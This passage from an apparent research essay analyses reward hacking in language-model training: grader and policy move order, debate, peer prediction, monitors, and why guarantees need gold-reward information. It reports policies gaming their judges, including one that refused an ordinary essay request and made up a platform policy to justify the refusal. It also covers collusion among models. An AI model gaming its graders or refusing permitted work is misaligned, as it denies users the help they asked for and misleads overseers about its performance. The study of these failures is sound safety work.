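| Policy | Gauthier and colleagues, and Makar-Limanov and colleagues in STA-RLHF | The grader fits its new labels almost fully between policy updates |
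| Grader or reward designer | Wang and colleagues, and Chakraborty and colleagues in PARL | The policy reaches its best response before the reward changes |

According to Gauthier and colleagues, Chu and colleagues also have the policy move first, but the follower is an adversarial distribution of preferences instead of a grader. Among methods where the reward moves first, PARL needs second derivatives of the policy, which Wang and colleagues consider impractical for language models. Their own method avoids these derivatives because the KL penalty gives the policy's best response as a formula.

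Real training often follows neither schedule. In the language-model experiment on FPO, the policy and the grader each took one optimisation step for every four prompts, so the grader never came close to fully fitting. In the neural-network test, the policy took 15 steps before each round of grader training, which is closer to the schedule that makes the grader the leader. FPO beat the standard method in both experiments, but neither tests the theory under the conditions it assumes.

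A frozen grader moves first, but developers trained it to predict labels without accounting for how a policy would respond. When developers refit the grader after every small policy update, the policy moves first, and standard algorithms train it without accounting for how the grader will respond. Reward hacking on a frozen grader and alignment collapse can both happen because the player that moves first is trained as if the other would not react.

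## Whether any of these guarantees holds without the true reward

Anticipating the next refit helped the policy only because each refit used labels tied to the gold reward. The other proposals with a guarantee also use outside information, such as a correlation that designers trust or a validator that confirms flaws. A short argument shows what any of these games can guarantee without that information.

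### Swapping Right and Trick

In the original world, Right is worth 1 and Trick is worth 0. The swapped world reverses these values but keeps everything else the same, including the wording of the answers and the players' payoff formulas. Every score, label and verdict is the same in both worlds.

| Answer | Gold reward, original world | Gold reward, swapped world |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 |
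| Partial | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trick | 0 | 1 |
| Reference policy's average | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The argument has four steps:

1. The players, strategies, payoffs and signals are the same in both worlds, so the two games are the same game.
2. The same game has the same equilibria. Training also runs the same way, update by update, if it starts from the same random numbers.
3. Suppose an equilibrium produces a grader with a single best answer. A new policy trained on that frozen grader gives that answer in both worlds.
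4. If the answer is Right, the policy earns 0 in the swapped world. If it is Trick, the policy earns 0 in the original world. If it is Partial, the policy earns 0.6, which is less than the reference policy's 0.62 in the original world.

So no grader with a single best answer is unexploitable in both worlds, even in the weak sense. Ties don't help, because a new policy may settle on any of the tied answers. A grader that puts Partial first fails the weak form only narrowly. It would pass if the reference policy gave Right and Trick 15% of the time each, because that policy would earn 0.57 in both worlds. No grader can pass the strong form in both worlds, because the only best answer is Right in one and Trick in the other.

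The argument holds for zero-sum and general-sum payoffs, any order of moves and any amount of computing power. A game may have one equilibrium that favours Right and another that favours Trick, but designers can't choose between them without knowing which world they are in.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument requires the swap to leave every signal unchanged, but many real signals would change. If Trick were the good answer, careful annotators would label it as good. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee only for games in which no signal depends on the gold reward. If even one signal would probably differ in the swapped world, the two games differ, and their equilibria may too.

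A weak signal of the true reward can be enough if its errors don't favour the exploit. Suppose annotators compare Right with Trick, and each picks the better answer 60% of the time. A single comparison is wrong 40% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent comparisons is wrong only about 2% of the time. If Trick is persuasive enough to fool 60% of annotators, however, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more labels makes an error more likely.

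The swap argument also applies when only part of a task has labels. If designers have labels for mathematics but none for essays, exchanging the gold rewards of two essays changes no label, so the labels alone guarantee nothing about essays. Designers can still hope that a grader trained on mathematics will judge essays well, but that assumes the grader generalises, which the game does not ensure.

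The table gives the result of this test for each game. Its last row is peer prediction, which rewards several models for answers that help predict the other models' answers.

| Game | Where information about the gold reward enters | What the guarantee covers | How strong it is | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum grader without limits | Nowhere | Nothing | None, since every answer scores 0 | The grader's freedom to lower every score |
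| Zero-sum grader limited by evidence | The set of rewards that the evidence allows | Policy | A lower bound on the gold reward | A gold reward outside the set, or answers the reference policy never gives |
| Verifier paid for accuracy, moving first | True labels for the training questions | Reward | In theory, no prover can fool it | No sound verifier exists, or the training prover misses an exploit |
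| Fixed judge between policy and critic | The judge's response to a real flaw | Policy | Honest answers win under perfect play; otherwise only experiments | A critic that misses flaws, or a judge that believes bluffs |
| Separate exploit-finder | People, rules or a second grader that label the exploits | Reward | Experiments only | Exploits that the finder never produces or the labeller doesn't recognise |
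| Designer paid for the policy's results | The designer's model of the user's utility | Reward | At least the reference policy's gold reward | A wrong utility model |
| Policy that anticipates refitting | True labels for the policy's latest answers | Policy | In the simplest case, the same as training on the gold reward | Partial refitting, or a new policy trained on the frozen grader |
| Peer prediction | The models' own answers, if these depend on the truth | Policy | Honest answers are one equilibrium among several | Collusion, or an easier signal to agree on |

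Every game whose guarantee covers the reward requires someone or something to judge what particular answers are worth. Some guarantees that cover only the policy require less.

### Labels on some of the tasks

Random checks are the simplest way to use a few gold labels. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies them for classes in which students grade each other's essays. Teaching assistants regrade a random share p of the essays. A student's reward for grading depends on agreement with the assistant on those essays and is fixed on the rest. If careful grading takes effort c and raises the expected reward on a checked essay by d, careful and honest grading is a student's best strategy whenever p is above c/d, whatever the other students do. With c = 0.1 and d = 0.5, assistants need to check just over one essay in five.

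The same design works for training a policy. If designers pay the gold reward with probability p and a constant W otherwise, the average reward is

p · gold(x, y) + (1 − p) · W

Giving the policy the gold reward on a randomly checked fraction p of its answers, and no reward signal on the rest, ranks policies exactly as the gold reward does. No policy can exploit this scheme, however small p is. Learning is slower, though, because at p = 0.01 only one answer in a hundred provides a training signal. The checks must also fall at random on the answers the policy gives during training, so labels for one kind of task, or for answers collected before training, don't suffice.

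In a small experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained for 150 steps on problems with known answers. Its accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 9.6) when the reward was the true label, but stayed flat when the reward was a judge's verdict.

During the plateau in training, a judge with 7 billion parameters still accepted 47% to 54% of wrong answers, and the other judges accepted 76% to 99%. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Gold labels helped a 0.5-billion-parameter policy less. It started at 33%, gained 4.8 points by step 100, and finished at 32%. Each policy had only two runs with gold labels, so these figures are rough.

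### A trusted reference policy

A developer can guarantee doing no worse than the reference policy without any information about the gold reward, by not training. Guaranteeing any improvement requires some information about the gold reward. In the max-min method of Liu, Sun and Zheng, that information is r, the correlation between the proxy and the gold reward on the reference policy's answers.

The stricter scores (0.7, 0.5 and 0.4) have a correlation with the gold reward of 0.91 in the original world and −0.996 in the swapped one. A designer who assumes 0.91 in the swapped world trains the policy to give Right every time. According to the formula, the policy should improve, but its gold reward falls from 0.52 to 0. Theorem 1 is still correct, because it applies only if the gold reward is in the set, and here it isn't.

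A few dozen labelled answers would expose a mistake that large. But a sample of the reference policy's answers contains no evidence about answers that policy never gives. Swapping the gold rewards of two such answers would change neither r nor any label, so Theorem 1 can guarantee nothing about them.

### A judge that needs to see the flaw

In debate, the information about the gold reward comes from how differently the judge responds to a true objection and a bluff. Suppose the critic always objects, and the judge rejects an answer 90% of the time after a true objection and 30% of the time after a bluff. Right then wins 70% of its debates. If the critic always finds the flaw in Trick, Trick wins 10%.

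With a much weaker critic, Right still wins more often than Trick. If the critic finds the flaw only 5% of the time and bluffs otherwise, Trick wins 67% of the time, three points behind Right. But a small bias in the judge can now reverse the order. If Trick's confident style makes the judge believe bluffs against it 25% of the time instead of 30%, Trick wins about 72% and the policy learns to give it. Training favours Right only if the critic's signal is stronger than the judge's bias towards Trick.

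Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in the correlation between their judge's verdicts and an exact answer checker, so they needed the gold reward even to detect it. On tasks without a checker, a developer could not measure this correlation and would have little idea how well the judge responds to a real flaw.

### Agreement between independent models

Peer prediction tries to do without gold labels altogether. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several participants answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert has just read, called the source, receives

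log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict other answers, because all the answers depend on the same truth. The expert earns a higher score for more accurate probabilities.

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, and yes and no are equally likely to be true. Each model's own view is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's, so honest answers match 68% of the time. The table gives each model's average score under different joint strategies.

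| What both models report | What the expert expects | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Their honest view | Honest answers | 0.07 |
| The opposite of their view | Reversed answers | 0.07 |
| "Yes" every time | "Yes" every time | 0 |
| "Yes" every time | Honest answers | 0.31 |
| A shared but irrelevant feature | That feature | 0.69 |

If only one model reversed its answers, it would average −0.21, so honesty is an equilibrium. But two models that both reverse their answers earn exactly as much as two honest ones, which is the same swap as before. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves a general version. It compares participants who report truthfully with participants whose private signals have exchanged labels and who exchange them back when reporting. Both groups give the same reports and hold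 the same beliefs about each other, so any mechanism pays them the same. A mechanism designed without knowing how the signals are distributed therefore can't make truthful reporting pay strictly more than relabelled reporting in every case.

Kong and Schoenebeck consider such relabelling unnatural because it would take extreme coordination. They design a mechanism that rewards individuals for agreeing with each other and the group for disagreeing. Under this mechanism, truthful reporting gives a strictly higher payoff than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except for relabellings. The coordination argument is less reassuring for language models, since copies of one model may coordinate without communicating.

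Knowing the distribution of signals can break the symmetry between truthful and reversed reports. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), the mechanism is given this distribution, and for signals with two possible values, a careful choice of scoring rule gives truthful reporting a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. If 70% of claims are true, participants who reverse their answers approve far too few. But someone must first learn the 70% figure, which is information about the gold reward.

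The bottom row of the table is more worrying for reward hacking, because the models can agree perfectly on a feature that has nothing to do with the truth, such as whether an answer is long, and earn ten times as much as honest models. Gao and colleagues make this point about essays, where length and formatting are easy to see and good grading takes work. They prove that no mechanism can guarantee that the truthful equilibrium gives everyone the highest payoff if it uses only participants' reports and no information about how the signals are distributed. If the useful signal takes effort to obtain and the useless one doesn't, there are always settings in which every participant prefers the equilibrium based on the useless signal.

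They also compare two ways of adding random checks. One pays participants by peer prediction on unchecked essays, and the other pays a fixed amount. With enough checks, the fixed payment makes truthful reporting best whatever the others do. Peer prediction needs at least as many checks to reach a weaker guarantee, that truthful reporting is the equilibrium that pays everyone most. Under peer prediction, the checks also have to outweigh the reward for going along with the group. This comparison holds if the no-effort equilibrium pays more than the truthful one when there are no checks and effort is free, a condition that all the mechanisms they examined meet under natural assumptions.

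*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) offers a common scale for such comparisons, on which a mechanism scores 1 if it does as well as checking every task against the truth and 0 if it does no better than random payment.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result because, in the theorem, each participant has only a single private answer to report or distort, so the irrelevant feature that Gao and colleagues worry about doesn't exist.

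A second theorem drops the shared beliefs but needs large numbers of participants and experts, at least

(16K/ε) · log(K/ε + |A|/δ)

of each. K measures how much beliefs vary, ε is the most that a participant can gain by lying, |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With K = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, this comes to about 1,500 of each. For free-form answers of up to about a thousand characters, it is about 1.6 million. The bound is sufficient, not necessary, but the experiments are a long way from it.

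In the training experiment, four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one instructed to deceive, answered 37,079 questions from 85 domains. The expert was a 135-million-parameter model with no extra training. Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores, which recovered most of the loss. Training on scores from an ordinary judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

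Peer prediction also did well at telling honest from deceptive participants, and it still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

These are good results for such a small expert, but three of the four copies answered honestly, and an honest majority is a signal tied to the gold reward. If most participants had told the same lie, the same scores could have favoured it. The policy also trained on a fixed set of pairs, so the participants never had many rounds to adapt to the expert. In the example above, an expert that keeps expecting honest answers gives models that always say "yes" a score of 0.31, over four times the honest score. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

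### How close a grader must come to the gold reward

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, an unhackable grader must either rank policies exactly as the gold reward does or score them all the same. This leaves little room for designers who have only some information about the gold reward to build a grader that is nearly right and still safe to train on. The theorem also holds for any smaller set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every small change to its probabilities.

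In the three-answer example, a policy's average score and average gold reward are both weighted sums of the same three probabilities. Policies with equal average scores lie on parallel straight lines, and so do policies with equal average gold reward. If the two sets of lines have different slopes, some small change to the policy raises one average and lowers the other. The slopes match only if the grader's score for Partial is exactly 60% of the way from its score for Trick to its score for Right.

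The stricter scores place Partial only a third of the way from Trick to Right, so they rank an even mixture of the two above it.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when we consider only policies that nearly maximise a reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets. The set of policies within a KL limit of the reference policy also contains an open set, so the theorem applies there too.

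The result changes if only finitely many policies are available. As long as at least two of them behave differently, there is always a non-constant, unhackable reward that ranks them differently from the gold reward. If each policy must always give the same answer, scores of 1 for Right and 0 for both Partial and Trick are unhackable, because they only tie Partial with Trick. These scores become hackable once policies can mix answers, because an even mixture of Right and Trick scores 0.5 against Partial's 0, although its gold reward is 0.5 and Partial's is 0.6.

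Even with finitely many policies, a reward that leaves out part of the true reward can be hackable. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1. A reward that counts two of the rooms is unhackable. One that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a policy with a low score and a high gold reward as a failure of the grader, although training would rarely find such a policy. Even a hackable grader may never be hacked in practice. They conclude that learned rewards are better used as aids to finding a policy than as specifications to optimise, and that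 developers should validate the policy before deploying it.

### A stronger judge in place of the gold reward

Developers often use a stronger model as a stand-in when they can't observe the gold reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this for general instruction-following in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. It scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores. Some judges gave a score directly and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

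The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The last column describes what happened to the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b.

| Training judge | Agreement | Score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
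| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement before training didn't predict the outcome. The two judges with almost the same agreement, about 86, had opposite results. Neither larger judges without reasoning nor a KL penalty prevented the decline, though the larger judges delayed it.

Judges that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning solved the problem by the study's own gold standard, but the researchers then found that the Llama policy was earning high scores for refusals. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and cited a platform policy against writing text. After marking the end of its response, it went on to praise the refusal as correct and make up the policy it had cited. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 answers they inspected. They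 rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times to warn against it, but the model still gave these answers high scores.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative-writing prompts and 39% of hard prompts. The other two policies didn't match its results. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. This policy inserted extra requirements into its answers, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own.

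The smaller judge may have copied the stronger judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. That would explain why exploits learned against the smaller judge transferred, but the study didn't test this. Three language-model judges rewarded the same worthless answers, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that an answer is good when the judges may share a flaw.

### More monitors and the same policy

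Adding monitors, such as a model that reads the policy's reasoning or a second judge that looks for manipulation, may not prevent such failures. The policy still maximises a single number, the combined reward, and the swap argument applies to that number as it does to one grader's score. Suppose each of three monitors misses a tenth of all possible exploits, independently of the others. Of 10,000 kinds of exploit, about 10 would get past all three, and the policy needs only one. If the monitors tended to miss the same exploits, more would get through.

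The policy can also get a new score at every training step, while the grader learns about the gold reward only from the labels people have supplied.

Adversarial training can get more information from the same number of human labels. Suppose a worthless kind of answer appears once in a million samples, and people can label 1,000 answers. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including one. If a model trained to find exploits produces that kind of answer one time in ten, people will see about 100 examples among the 1,000 they label. The information still comes from people, but the search directs their labeling to answers the reward model scores wrongly.

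The reasoning-judge experiment supports this reply, because a hundred answers were enough for people to recognise a strategy that the judges had rewarded. The reply fails when people can't recognise the exploit. If Trick fools 60% of annotators, an exploit-finder that shows them more Tricks also gives the grader more wrong labels, and the grader becomes more confident in preferring Trick.
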